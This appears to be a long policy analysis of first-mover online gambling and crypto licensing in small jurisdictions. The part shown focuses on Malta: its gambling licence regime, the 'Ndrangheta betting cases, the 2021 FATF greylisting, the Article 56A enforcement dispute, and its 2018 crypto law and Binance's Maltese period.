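# Early Crypto and Online Gambling Licensing in Malta, the Isle of Man, Gibraltar and Bermuda: Did It Attract Risky Firms, and What Follows for AI?

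## How small jurisdictions license industries whose customers are elsewhere

Several small jurisdictions earn part of their income by licensing firms whose customers almost all live in other countries. Online gambling and crypto (digital tokens such as bitcoin, and the exchanges and lenders that deal in them) suit this arrangement because the firms need little more than an office and some servers. The Isle of Man, a self-governing island between Britain and Ireland, passed its online gambling law in 2001. Malta, an EU member state, followed in 2004. By the end of 2018, Malta, Gibraltar and Bermuda all had rules in force for crypto firms, while most large countries had none. Gibraltar and Bermuda are British overseas territories with their own legislatures. Malta has fewer than 600,000 residents, the Isle of Man and Bermuda fewer than 100,000 each, and Gibraltar around 40,000.

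Laws like these are first-mover regimes, meaning that a legislature licenses a new industry before most larger countries do, partly to attract firms. An early law can be strict, or it can be "light-touch", with fewer conditions, weaker checks or lighter supervision than a firm's main markets would impose. The firms that come may be good, bad or just new. Whether the four places ended up with more than their share of risky firms has to be judged from the record, and the answer matters to small governments that now want AI companies to set up in their jurisdictions.

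### Why sell licences, and why sell them early

A place with 80,000 people has a narrow economy, and one new industry can change its public finances. The industry brings in licence fees and taxes, pays salaries, and creates work for local lawyers, accountants and company-service firms. Online gambling brings in about 14% of the Isle of Man's national income, according to *Online Gambling* (2025), a guide from the island's Financial Intelligence Unit, which receives reports of suspected financial crime. The licence conditions help keep some of that money on the island by requiring operators to set up a Manx company and appoint a local official or operations manager.

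Small jurisdictions can offer a speed that Germany or the United States cannot. A bill has fewer committees and interest groups to get past, and a founder can meet the responsible minister without much trouble. ENV Media, a trade publisher on gambling markets, contrasts small jurisdictions that react quickly with large nations that wait on bureaucracy and the courts. This is an impression, but a plausible one. Lines of authority can also be short. In Gibraltar, according to The Legal 500's legal guide *Gibraltar*, the Minister for Gambling is also the licensing authority and appoints the Gambling Commissioner, who regulates the firms and must protect the territory's good reputation.

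When a small jurisdiction depends on an industry, a regulator who revokes a large licence puts neighbours out of work, and there are few people between the industry and whoever makes the decision. This doesn't prove that anyone went easy on a firm, but it gives regulators in all four jurisdictions an incentive to do so. They need some other reason to be strict, such as fear of damaging the jurisdiction's reputation.

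### The firm's country or the customer's

Under point-of-supply licensing, the authority where a firm is based licenses it, wherever its customers live. Under a point-of-consumption rule, the firm must obey the law of each country where it has customers. Small jurisdictions' licensing business depends heavily on the point-of-supply principle, because a licence from the Isle of Man or Malta is worth much more if it lets a firm serve many countries than if the firm must also apply in each one.

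In 2014, Britain moved from licensing online gambling by the operator's location to licensing it by the customer's. Until then, as the law firm Taylor Wessing recounts in *Gambling*, an operator could serve British customers with a licence from any approved, or "white listed", jurisdiction, and the law treated that licence as a British one. The government grew concerned that operators would do only what their overseas licensing authority required. From 1 November 2014, foreign operators needed a licence from Britain's own Gambling Commission. The change was important because the United Kingdom had by then become the largest gambling market in Europe, according to Mondaq's guide to British gambling law. Other countries brought in local licences too, and by 2022 the law firm DLA Piper's *Gambling Laws of the World* described global service on a single licence as belonging to a past ".com era".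 A home licence still covers the firm's base and helps with banks and business partners.

Crypto has moved less far toward regulation by the customer's country. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, calls the firm's base the "home" jurisdiction and the customer's country the "host". *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (FATF, 2026) says that governments must at minimum license or register crypto firms created in their territory, and may require the same of foreign firms that serve their residents. Of 96 jurisdictions with a regime for crypto firms in 2025, 80 licensed or registered at least the domestic ones. According to the FATF, only 46% of jurisdictions extended their rules to foreign firms based on those firms' activity in their market. The FATF holds that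 the home government has primary responsibility for supervision, but warns that differences between regimes allow regulatory arbitrage, in which firms choose where to be based in order to come under weaker or cheaper rules.

Under point-of-supply licensing, the home jurisdiction keeps the fees, taxes and jobs, while most of the losses from a firm that fails or misbehaves fall on people who live and vote elsewhere.

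### What a regulator checks

Before licensing a firm, the regulator checks whether its owners and managers are honest, competent and solvent. This fit-and-proper check depends on knowing who the owners are, so the regulator looks past any nominees or holding companies for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The FATF's standard for crypto firms requires authorities to stop criminals and their associates from holding a significant or controlling stake, or a management post.

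People can get past this check in several ways. The Isle of Man Financial Intelligence Unit lists nominee directors, trusts layered across several countries, and second passports bought in a different name through investment schemes. After a year-long study that led to *Risks of Gaming and Gambling* (2026), the FATF added that criminals can keep their shareholdings below the size at which a regulator looks, as Paul O'Donoghue reports in *FATF publishes new gambling AML risk indicators, flags 'smurfing' threat*. Inexperience used to give such people away, because running a casino took some skill. But *Money Laundering Risk Assessment for Gambling Published* (February 2026), from the Isle of Man's Gambling Supervision Commission, draws attention to "turnkey solutions", ready-made businesses that let people with minimal experience set up fast and gain access to banking.

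Supervision begins once a firm is licensed, meaning that it holds the regulator's permission and is not merely registered as a company there. Much of this supervision concerns anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require firms to identify customers, trace the source of their funds and report suspicions. It can be unclear which firm must do this in a white-label arrangement, where a site runs under one firm's brand on another firm's licence and platform, because the company that owns the brand may hold no licence. On the Isle of Man, the holder of a full licence must register and check the white label's players as well as its own, while the holder of a sub-licence checks its own players. The holder of a network licence may accept players from partner operators around the world without registering them, relying on checks by partners that the Manx regulator may never have examined.

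Reports of suspicious activity give a supervisor some idea of which firms are looking for it. The Financial Intelligence Unit found that a single licence holder sent 93% of all the reports from the island's gambling sector over five years. That firm may simply have had most of the players, or the others may not have been looking very hard. The percentage alone doesn't show which, so a supervisor would also want each firm's customer numbers.

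When a licensed firm closes, its customers find out how well the earlier checks worked. A regulator can suspend or revoke the firm's licence, but that doesn't return customers' money. The main protection is segregated funds, which means the firm keeps customers' money apart from its own so that it survives the firm's failure. For example, a firm might fail owing £10 million to customers and £10 million to other creditors, with £10 million left in the bank. If it mixed the money, everyone gets about 50p in the pound. If it kept the customers' £10 million apart, they get all of it back and the other creditors get nothing. But a firm in trouble has a strong incentive to borrow from the customers' account, and a regulator who reads only the annual accounts will learn of it late.

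### Who checks the regulator

Governments also assess one another against the FATF's 40 recommendations. Teams of evaluators visit each country to judge its laws and, increasingly, whether those laws work. Regional bodies do much of this work. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, assesses Malta, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man, while a Caribbean counterpart assesses Bermuda. Darbyshire (2026), in *MoneyVal inspector arrives in Isle of Man for crucial evaluation*, describes a visit in progress, with evaluators interviewing industry, regulators and government agencies from 28 September to 9 October 2026. The island will be rated on each recommendation on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. The previous visit, in 2016, found several weak areas and put the island into "enhanced follow-up".

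A country that does badly may be put on the greylist, the FATF's public list of countries it monitors closely for weak money-laundering controls. The FATF decides which countries to list, though Darbyshire attributes that power to MONEYVAL's evaluators. A listed country commits to an action plan with deadlines and comes off the list after finishing the plan and passing an on-site visit, as Algeria and Namibia did in June 2026 (FATF 2026). *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, which the FATF published on 19 June 2026, lists none of the four jurisdictions, but it does list two other small financial centres, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Monaco came off the list in October. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries outside the EU, so Malta, an EU member, cannot be on it.

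Finland's financial regulator explains in *International cooperation* (2026) that the FATF does not require banks to apply extra checks to customers from greylisted countries, and that it discourages cutting off whole classes of customer. The FATF does call for extra checks or outright countermeasures for countries on its separate blacklist, which in October 2026 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Small financial centres still fear the greylist. Bettina Roth, head of the Isle of Man's financial regulator, told local businesses that one listed jurisdiction put its own loss at £38 billion, or 11% of GDP. That implies an economy of roughly £345 billion, many times the size of any of the four jurisdictions, so the case is at best a loose guide to their risk. But a small place that depends on cross-border finance has fewer other sources of income.

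Pressure from the FATF also affects gambling firms, although the FATF has no role in licensing them. Bjoerck (2026) argues in *Why the FATF matters to gambling operators* that its decisions can reshape whole gambling markets. The greylist does not measure whether licensees stay solvent, so a crypto lender could lose all its customers' savings without bringing its home country any closer to being listed.

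### Five things that "scandal" runs together

News coverage of offshore licensing tends to put very different events under one word. Each case in the following sections goes under one or more of these headings:

1. Criminals control a licensee. The firm may launder money, defraud people or do both behind a working casino site. The failure lies in the fit-and-proper check, or in missing a later change of owner.
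2. A lawful licensee collapses. Firms in new industries fail often, and a regulator who never allowed it would have to turn away nearly every newcomer. The thing to find out is whether customers got their money back.
3. A firm uses the jurisdiction's name without a licence. It may have registered a company there, or have no link at all. The regulator never vetted it, and can fairly answer only for how quickly it warned the public.
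4. A licensee harms people in countries where its service is illegal. Point-of-supply licensing makes this possible even for an honest and solvent firm, since the home regulator may see nothing wrong.
5. The firm is sound. It pays its customers and keeps to its conditions, and newspapers have no reason to mention it, so any tally built from press reports will undercount it.

A firm can change categories over time or belong to two at once. For example, a well-run bookmaker that pays every winner can also take bets from people in a country that bans such bets.

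### Attracting bad applicants and admitting them

"The regime attracted risky firms" can mean that a larger share of applicants were bad, or that the regulator licensed a larger share of the bad applicants. Suppose 100 firms apply for a licence and 20 are bad, meaning that criminals control them, they mislead or endanger customers, or they are likely to fail with customers' money. Screening rejects three quarters of the bad firms and a tenth of the good ones. Then 5 bad and 72 good firms get licences, so 6.5% of the 77 licensees are bad. The table shows how this result changes with a different mix of applicants, with different screening, and with both.

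| Invented case | Bad firms among 100 applicants | Share of bad firms rejected | Applications refused | Licensees | Bad licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd, good screening | 20 | three quarters | 23 | 77 | 5 (6.5%) |
| Worse crowd, good screening | 40 | three quarters | 36 | 64 | 10 (16%) |
| Ordinary crowd, weak screening | 20 | one quarter | 13 | 87 | 15 (17%) |
| Worse crowd, weak screening | 40 | one quarter | 16 | 84 | 30 (36%) |

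The two middle rows are nearly identical in the last column, so someone who counts only bad licensees cannot tell a regulator that screens well but draws worse applicants from a careless one. Refusals do distinguish them, since the careful regulator refuses 36 applicants and the careless one 13, though firms often withdraw before a refusal, which makes the count less reliable. The effects of worse applicants and weak screening multiply. The odds that a licensee is bad equal the odds that an applicant is bad, times the bad firms' chance of approval, divided by the good firms' chance. In the last row, worse applicants raise those odds by a factor of about 2.7 and weak screening by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 8.

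The two also do not stay independent for long, since a reputation for refusing people keeps some of them from applying. The Financial Intelligence Unit finds criminal gambling operations most widespread in poorly regulated parts of Southeast Asia, which fits the guess that criminals go where checks are weakest. By the Unit's account, though, a good reputation attracts some of the worst firms as well as honest ones, because a criminal group may accept closer scrutiny to get a licence from a reputable place if looking legitimate makes its laundering more effective.

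Three kinds of evidence would settle whether the four regimes did worse than they should have. One is the failure rate among all licensees, including sound firms that drew little attention. Small numbers make this rate hard to interpret. If each licensee independently had the 6.5% chance of being bad from the first row, a regime with 15 licensees would still have about a 37% chance of having no bad ones.

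Another comparison is the same rate in other jurisdictions, for the same industry in the same years. The first jurisdiction to license a young industry may receive whatever mix of firms that industry contains, because they have nowhere else to apply. Some of the risk also comes from the business itself. Britain's Gambling Commission rates remote casino, betting and bingo as high risk for money laundering in its own, much larger market.

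It also matters who bore the losses when licensed firms failed. If owners and lenders did, the failure was an ordinary business loss. If foreign customers did while the jurisdiction kept the licence fees, the regime's mistakes harmed people abroad, and a low failure rate would do little to make up for their losses.

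## Malta: online gambling since 2004

Malta's Remote Gaming Regulations took effect in April 2004, a few weeks before the country joined the EU. The EU treaties give firms in one member state the freedom to provide services in the others. For two decades Malta has argued that this freedom lets a gambling firm with a Maltese licence take bets from players across the EU. Germany and Austria, among others, disagree. Operators bought the licence anyway, and gambling is now one of Malta's larger industries.

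### What the licence covers and what it costs

The 2004 regulations created four classes of licence. Class 1 covered casino games and class 2 covered fixed-odds betting, where the operator can lose to the player. Class 3 was for firms that take a commission on games between players, such as poker, and class 4 was for companies that host other operators on their platform. A firm with several products needed several licences. The Gaming Act of 2018 replaced the classes with a business-to-consumer (B2C) licence for firms that deal with players and a business-to-business (B2B) licence for firms that supply games and software to other gambling companies. It also extended the licence term from five years to ten.

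The 2018 rules impose a 5% gaming tax only on revenue from players in Malta. Licensees also pay an annual fee and a "compliance contribution", a percentage of revenue that falls as revenue grows, up to a fixed maximum payment. Malta taxes company profits at 35%, which is high for Europe, but shareholders can claim back six sevenths of the tax when the company pays out the profits as dividends. On a profit of €10 million, the company pays €3.5 million, the shareholders get €3 million back, and the treasury keeps €500,000, or 5%. Trading companies in general can use this refund, so operators that came to Malta for the tax did not need a special gambling law to benefit.

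### The sector in 2025

At the end of 2025, 302 companies held 311 gaming licences, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Malta Gaming Authority (MGA), the island's gambling regulator. This count includes land-based businesses and firms with suspended licences. Licensees employed about 15,000 people in Malta. The MGA estimates that the total is 19,150 jobs, or 6.5% of the workforce, when it includes the lawyers, auditors, software firms and others who serve them. It puts the industry at 6.3% of Malta's economic output, or 8.2% including the effects on other businesses. These shares come from national statistics that include casinos, the National Lottery and some firms without an MGA licence but leave out business-to-business suppliers, so they only roughly measure what the licensing law brings in. The MGA collected €82.4 million in fees, levies and tax.

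The number of online gambling staff working on activities under a Maltese licence fell from 10,305 to 10,115 during the year. Licensees and their sister companies increased their staff in Malta on other work, typically for operations licensed in other countries, from 3,156 to 3,974. All the growth in online jobs therefore came from work outside the Maltese licence, as one would expect when more countries adopt point-of-consumption rules. Malta has also shifted toward licensing suppliers, with 171 B2B licences in 2025, up from 68 in 2018.

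The MGA's announcement of the report, *The MGA publishes its 2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements*, gives some idea of how it screens and supervises. In 2025 the MGA received 38 applications for new licences and issued 19. It ran 1,266 background checks and sent the harder cases, 20 companies and 38 individuals, to a committee, which found seven of them not fit and proper. Its governing council approved 17 new applications and rejected two, both because the information was false, misleading or incomplete. Two rejections is low, but the published figures don't separate applicants who withdrew from those still waiting.

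Checks on existing licensees look thinner. The MGA completed 15 full compliance audits, about one for every 20 companies, and 109 narrower reviews. It issued 30 financial penalties totalling €162,520, an average of about €5,400, in an industry with €1.42 billion in value added. It also suspended one licence and cancelled two. Small fines may mean that the firms mostly follow the rules, or that the regulator prefers not to punish them. The Italian cases are a better test because someone other than the MGA was investigating the same firms.

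### Operation "Gambling", 2015

Early on 22 July 2015, Italian police moved against an online betting network that prosecutors linked to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. A judge in Reggio Calabria ordered 28 people into custody and 13 under house arrest, according to a newspaper article in the archive of Messina Antiusura (2024), an Italian anti-usury group. Other early reports gave 51 arrests. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported in *Italy* (2015) that investigators had seized 45 Italian companies, 11 foreign ones and 82 websites. The leading suspect was Mario Gennaro, general director of the Malta-based betting company Betuniq. Prosecutors accused him of heading a criminal association for illegal gambling, tax evasion and money laundering, and they valued the tax evasion operation at €2 billion.

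Investigators alleged that the clans ran betting and poker sites through companies they set up abroad, which kept the profits out of reach of Italian tax. An article in the Messina Antiusura (2018) archive describes how the clans then laundered money through betting accounts in the names of people who had agreed to this or knew nothing about it. Malta extradited Gennaro, who began to cooperate with the prosecutors within weeks of his arrest. His cooperation makes their account of the business more credible than an untested accusation.

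Prosecutors say that the network had earlier worked with licences from the Dutch Antilles, Panama and Romania, and that it moved its base to whichever country was best for tax, while its decisions were always made in Reggio Calabria. If so, it was looking for a low-tax base with a usable licence, and Malta was one of several places that offered one. Malta's regulator let the network in and left it alone for about four years, though Malta's early law did not create it.

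The MGA acted against six companies in about a week in July 2015. It suspended the licences of Uniq Group, which traded as Betuniq, and Betsolution4U. *Licences suspended for Uniq Group Limited (Betuniq) and Betsolution4U Limited*, the MGA's notice, attributes the decision to investigations and arrests by Italian law enforcement, with the help of the Maltese police. Alibaba Casino lost its licences from 23 July. On 28 July the MGA suspended Fenplay, Softbet and Soft Casino, the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia (2015) reported the next day in *Malta Gaming Authority suspends licences of another three companies*. The Italian authorities had not listed Fenplay for seizure, but its director was on their list of people to be held in custody. So the MGA went slightly further than the Italian seizures, but it was still acting on names listed by the Italian authorities.

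The suspensions came late if one newspaper report is right. According to MaltaToday's *Rogue Italian gaming companies threaten to sue Gaming Authority*, the alleged laundering network had already come to notice in 2011, the year in which Uniq Group started operating in Malta. The checks at licensing had turned up nothing against the company or its applicants, as MaltaToday's *Maltese lawyer, consultant in ‘Ndrangheta gaming bust, off the hook* relates. (Three of the companies, for their part, threatened to sue the MGA for millions of euros in damages.)

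Nominee shareholding may be part of the reason. Fenplay, Softbet and Soft Casino were held through fiduciary companies, which hold shares on behalf of clients. Another fiduciary firm, GVM Holdings, served the Uniq Group. A son of the former prime minister Lawrence Gonzi owned a third of GVM. Prosecutors initially listed him and a Maltese gaming consultant as suspects, but removed both in 2016.

Italian courts also had trouble establishing ownership. Prosecutors accused one defendant of holding a 25% stake in an online gambling company on Gennaro's behalf. The defendant's lawyer challenged a July 2019 appeal judgment before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, arguing that Gennaro himself had told investigators the shares belonged to the defendant's family. Ownership was still disputed in court four years later, even with a cooperating witness, so a licensing officer relying on application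 forms had little chance of identifying the true owner.

### The 2018 operations

In early 2018, police in Palermo arrested several members of organised crime groups in an operation called "Game Over". The MGA then reviewed every licensee with Italian owners or connections. It suspended one licence and cancelled another, and three more companies chose to leave, according to Focus Gaming News' *Five Italian companies exit Malta*. In this period the MGA suspended Phoenix after the arrest of an alleged mafia betting boss. It ordered Phoenix to stop all transactions, including withdrawals, according to MaltaToday's *Mafia betting boss arrested, Malta licence suspended, Gonzi son issues statement*. By contrast, in 2015 it had told Alibaba Casino to pay its players what it owed them. Freezing a suspect firm's payments can preserve evidence and stop money from leaving, but honest customers have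 to wait for their money.

"Galassia" followed in November 2018. Italian police alleged that several mafia clans had agreed to share out the online betting market, and they seized businesses in Italy and abroad worth more than €1 billion, according to the Italian-language newspaper Corriere di Malta. Two of the people arrested belonged to an 'Ndrangheta clan and had links to gaming companies in Malta. One betting brand in the case belonged to a Maltese holding company but did most of its business in Italy. A firm can have Maltese owners without the MGA being responsible for its customers.

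Galassia has led to at least one conviction. On 9 July 2024 a court convicted the businessman Antonio Ricci of criminal association between 2012 and 2018, according to the Italian site Progetto Touring. The Court of Cassation later accepted that this conviction showed he was dangerous in those years, but it sent the confiscation of assets he had acquired earlier back for reconsideration, because the conviction could not prove anything about that earlier period.

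Joseph Cuschieri, the MGA's executive chairman during the 2015 and early 2018 suspensions, later ran Malta's financial regulator. He resigned in November 2020 after newspapers reported that Yorgen Fenech, a Maltese casino owner, had paid for Cuschieri's 2018 trip to Las Vegas. The reports are evidence of how close a regulator and the people it regulates can get on a small island, but they did not concern the Italian licensees, and a resignation is not a finding of an offence.

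### How many licensees, and of what kind

The MGA suspended six companies in 2015, and another five lost or gave up their licences after the 2018 review. These eleven equal 3.6% of the 302 companies that held licences at the end of 2025, and the first six alone equal 2%. Both percentages are rough. The proper comparison is with every company that Malta licensed between 2004 and 2018, a larger number that would lower the share. But the count of eleven may be too low, because it includes only firms that were caught, and in both years Italian police acted before the MGA. Nobody showed that criminals controlled all eleven, and three of them simply left.

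The other outcomes are harder to count. Some licensees have failed, including Titanium Brace Marketing, a casino operator that went into liquidation while an Austrian player was trying to recover his losses. In 2025 the regulator, the MGA, examined 109 web addresses and found fraudulent references to itself or its licensees on 42 of them. But most licensees have neither collapsed nor appeared in a mafia case, and several are large public brands. Many of these otherwise sound firms have taken bets from people in countries where their service was illegal, which has caused far more litigation than organised crime has.

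### The greylisting of 2021

The FATF put Malta on its greylist in June 2021 and took it off in June 2022. It set out its reasons in an action plan, which required Malta to keep accurate information on companies' beneficial owners and to penalise companies and professionals who got it wrong. The plan also required Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit to do more to help police and prosecutors pursue tax crimes and related money laundering.

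The FATF's stated reasons for greylisting Malta included neither gambling nor crypto, although Malta had by then licensed online gambling for 17 years and had passed a crypto law in 2018. People who cite the greylisting as a verdict on Malta's gambling regime therefore claim more than the FATF did. The stated reasons do overlap with the Betuniq case, in which concealed ownership had let the network through and tax evasion was among the charges.

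### Article 56A and the refund claims

Austria requires a national concession to offer online casino games, and most Maltese licensees have none. Austrian courts treat a contract with an operator that lacks one as void, so a player who lost money can sue to get it back. Litigation funders, which pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, have made a business of these claims. Germany banned most online gambling until July 2021, and its courts have heard similar claims about that period.

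A player with an Austrian judgment would normally collect in Malta, where the operator keeps its assets. Under the EU's Brussels I bis Regulation, each member state must recognise and enforce civil judgments from the others. It can refuse in a few cases, such as when a judgment is manifestly contrary to its own public policy. According to Vixio's *EU Aims Potentially Fatal Blow At Malta's Bill 55* (2025), the player claims at stake total hundreds of millions of euros.

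In June 2023 the Maltese parliament passed Bill 55, which added Article 56A to the Gaming Act. The article requires Maltese courts to refuse a foreign judgment that upholds a claim against a Maltese licensee because its service was illegal in another member state, if the service was lawful under Maltese law. It also bars such claims against licensees in Maltese courts.

The MGA defends the article in its *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A*. It holds that the article adds no new ground for refusing judgments and only writes down a public policy Malta has followed for over 20 years. That policy treats unjustified barriers to gambling services from other member states as a breach of EU law. The MGA also points out that licensees must protect the funds of players in every country, and that the article does not stop anyone from suing them in other EU courts.

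Maltese judges have largely accepted this argument. The Civil Court used Article 56A to refuse recognition of an Austrian judgment, as the lawyer Joseph Mizzi (2026) describes in *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment*. In January 2026 another court reached the same result without needing the article, by applying EU law and the public-policy exception directly, according to Mondaq's *Article 56A in action*. This suggests that Austrian players might still have trouble collecting if Malta repealed the article.

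The most detailed case against Article 56A comes from Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice, who advises the judges but does not bind them. In his opinion of 23 April 2026, which the Court summarised in *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026), he called the article "manifestly incompatible" with the Brussels I bis Regulation. He reasoned that a court asked to enforce a foreign judgment cannot reopen it just because it thinks the foreign judge misapplied EU law. He also rejected the article's premise, since no EU rule obliges a member state to recognise another's gambling licence. He found that the article's purpose was to protect an industry that Malta's government calls essential, but the Court's case law does not treat economic damage as a matter of public policy.

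The Court itself issued four rulings in 2026 that touch on the dispute. The first three made life harder for Maltese operators:

- On 15 January, in a case called *Wunner*, the Court dealt with the Austrian player who had sued the two directors of Titanium Brace Marketing personally. It decided that his losses occurred in Austria, so Austrian law governs such a claim. Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies applicable law for online gambling torts* sets out the facts.
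- On 16 April the Court ruled that Germany had been entitled to ban online slot machines and some kinds of betting even when the operator held a Maltese licence. Players can therefore sue for their lost stakes. The press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026), adds that gambling with a firm licensed elsewhere does not by itself show that the player is abusing the law, and leaves questions of bad faith to national courts.
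- On 21 May it told national courts that they may weigh Article 56A when a creditor asks them to freeze an operator's bank accounts in the EU. An applicant for such an order has to show that it is urgent, and a law that blocks enforcement in Malta helps to show this, as the Maltese lawyer Damien Degiorgio, in *Maltese legislation prohibiting the enforcement of foreign judgments*, explains.

The ruling of 16 April weakens Malta's defence most, even though the Court was not asked about Article 56A. Malta argues that enforcing these judgments would breach the freedom to provide services, but the Court held that this freedom does not prevent a German-style ban or the refunds that follow from it.

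The fourth ruling, on 19 November, left open whether Article 56A is lawful, although it was supposed to settle the question. The Austrian litigation funder Spielerschutz Sigma had paid a lawyer for an opinion on the new law. She advised that it plainly broke EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it. Soon afterwards a Maltese court did apply it, and the funder sued her for the fee and its losses. The Court declined to answer the Austrian judge's questions, as its German-language press release, *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026), explains. Under Austrian law the lawyer is liable only if her advice was not reasonably defensible when she gave it, and resolving that did not require the Court to decide whether the advice was correct. Emiliou had recommended the same outcome, so his view of the article remains only an opinion.

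On 18 June 2025 the European Commission opened an infringement procedure, which it uses when it believes a member state is breaking EU law, with a letter giving Malta two months to reply. In its *June infringements package* (2025), the Commission objects that Malta makes its courts refuse judgments "systematically" and discourages foreigners from suing in Malta, where they are supposed to sue under EU rules. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a formal opinion and then take Malta to the Court of Justice. The case was still open in late November 2026, according to *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* (Halvorsen, 2026).

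Malta has objected to Austria's draft of a new gambling law through the EU's procedure for checking national rules on online services. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December* that, because of the objection, Austria cannot adopt the law before 7 December 2026 and must explain how it will respond. The Maltese newspaper Illum expects the Austrian rules to raise costs for operators with Maltese licences.

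## Malta: crypto from the 2018 law to EU-wide licences

Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), the island's financial regulator, told BusinessNow.mt that Malta's government decided in 2017 to make crypto a new pillar of the economy, and that crypto companies started arriving before any law existed to license them. He said the MFSA's board told the government that the industry needed a regulatory framework, because authorities abroad already associated crypto with fraud, money laundering and hacking. The law followed about a year after the promotion began. The company that later embarrassed Malta most arrived before the law and never held a Maltese licence.

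### The three laws of 2018

In July 2018 parliament passed three laws. One set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which certifies technology, at first blockchains (transaction records that many computers keep in common) and later AI systems. Another defined the kinds of software that firms could choose to submit for certification. The third, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, required firms from 1 November 2018 to have an MFSA licence to run a crypto exchange from Malta, hold customers' tokens, trade them, or advise on them. It also required a company selling a new token to the public to publish a "white paper" describing the project and its risks.

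The MFSA's *Malta leading the way in the regulation of Distributed Ledger Technology* (2018) called Malta the first country to regulate the field "in such a holistic manner". Gibraltar's crypto rules had taken effect that January, so the claim depends on the word "holistic", meaning that Malta's rules covered the technology as well as the finance.

Whether the Act applied depended on the token. The MFSA's Financial Instrument Test was a series of questions in a fixed order. If the token worked only on its issuer's own platform and had no value elsewhere, like points in a game, it was a "virtual token" and the Act did not apply. If it carried rights like those of a share, bond or derivative, EU securities law applied. If the holder could redeem it at face value in ordinary money, the rules for electronic money applied. Anything left over was a virtual financial asset, which the Act covered.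 Bitcoin fell into this group because people can use it anywhere, it gives no claim on a company, and nobody promises to redeem it. A token that paid out a share of a company's profits was treated as a security. Virtual financial assets came last in the test because Malta could not write its own licence for something EU law already treated as a security.

Firms dealing in virtual financial assets needed one of four licences:

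| Class | Permitted services | Could hold customers' money or tokens | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passing on orders, giving advice, placing new tokens with buyers | No | €50,000, or €25,000 with insurance |
| 2 | Any service except running an exchange or trading on its own account | Yes | €125,000 |
| 3 | Any service except running an exchange | Yes | €730,000 |
| 4 | Any service, including an exchange | Yes | €730,000 |

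The fees were small compared with the required capital. *Islands unchained* (Biedermann and Moncada, 2024) puts the minimum cost of obtaining a licence at €6,000 and the likely annual cost at a little over €5,500.

Firms had to apply through a "VFA agent", typically a law, accounting or company-service firm that the MFSA had registered for this work. The agent checked whether the applicant's owners and managers were fit and proper, then prepared, submitted and vouched for the application. The MFSA made its own decision. This gave the regulator, which had 230 staff in 2018 and a new industry to license, an inexpensive first screening of applicants. But the applicant paid the agent, so an agent who turned a client away was certain to lose the fee, while one who vouched for a crook risked losing its registration. Malta had met a similar problem with the fiduciary firms in the 2015 betting cases.

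### Binance, OKEx and the long wait for a licence

Binance, then on its way to becoming the world's largest crypto exchange, announced in March 2018 that it would open an office in Malta. Japan's regulator had just warned it for serving Japanese customers without registering. Joseph Muscat, Malta's prime minister, welcomed the company on Twitter the same day. Binance's rival OKEx, which renamed itself OKX in 2022, announced in April that it would move to Malta. By then the government was promoting Malta as the "Blockchain Island", and in September Muscat told the UN General Assembly that cryptocurrencies were the inevitable future of money.

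The Act had a transitional provision for firms like these. A company active in Malta before 1 November 2018 could operate for a year without a licence, and if it applied in that time, it could continue until the MFSA decided on its application. This made sense because the first agents had yet to register, so nobody could have applied on the day the Act took effect, and closing every firm at once would have hurt customers. But it also let firms operate from Malta, and talk about being there, for a year or more before anyone examined their owners.

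On 21 February 2020, after a newspaper described Binance as based in Malta, the MFSA announced that it had not authorised Binance and so did not supervise it. The MFSA added that it was looking into whether Binance had any activity on the island. Binance answered that it had no headquarters there. Nearly sixteen months after the Act took effect, the MFSA had still not issued any licences under it.

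The correction came less than four months after the transitional year ended, which is reasonably quick, but 23 months after the prime minister welcomed Binance. In that time, a customer abroad who searched for Binance's home would have found a head of government vouching for it. Binance was trading on Malta's name without a licence, but in this case the government itself had linked the country's name to the company.

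Licensing began in 2020, alongside what Buttigieg calls a "clean-up". He told BusinessNow.mt that more than 180 crypto companies had registered in Malta and 13 of them obtained a licence. On another occasion he told the press that 85% of the companies had left the island after the transition, according to The Shift News, a Maltese investigative site. That would leave about 27 companies, more than the 13 that obtained licences. Perhaps the counts come from different dates, or some companies stayed to do work that needed no licence.

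Many of the other 167 or so firms never got as far as a decision, so they can't all be counted as bad firms that the MFSA kept out. Crypto prices had collapsed in 2018, a class 4 licence tied up €730,000, and other EU countries still required much less. Some of the firms that left were surely sound companies that decided a Maltese licence wasn't worth the money. Even so, 7% is a very low rate of entry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Malta gave crypto licences to anyone who applied.

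### Why the worst exposure lay outside the licence

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. The conduct that prosecutors described ran from 2017 to 2022, which covers all of the company's Maltese period. The Shift News also cites the fraud charges that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought in 2023 and dropped in 2025. The harm was that a very large exchange ran for years without proper checks on who was using it. Binance's customers did not lose their deposits.

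The Act's requirements for an agent, capital and a fit-and-proper check took effect only when a firm applied for a licence. While the transition lasted and politicians were friendly, a company could associate itself with Malta without accepting supervision. According to Buttigieg, Malta had crypto-specific anti-money-laundering rules from November 2018, so firms in the transition probably had some duties on paper, but the regulator had not yet vetted the people responsible for carrying them out.

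Critics base their case on this gap. The Shift News argues that the "Blockchain Island" campaign let unregulated companies profit from a lack of oversight, process billions, and then leave when they had to comply with regulation. The article is polemical and gives no figure for the money laundered or lost through firms in the transition, though perhaps nobody has one. But its account of the order of events matches the regulator's.

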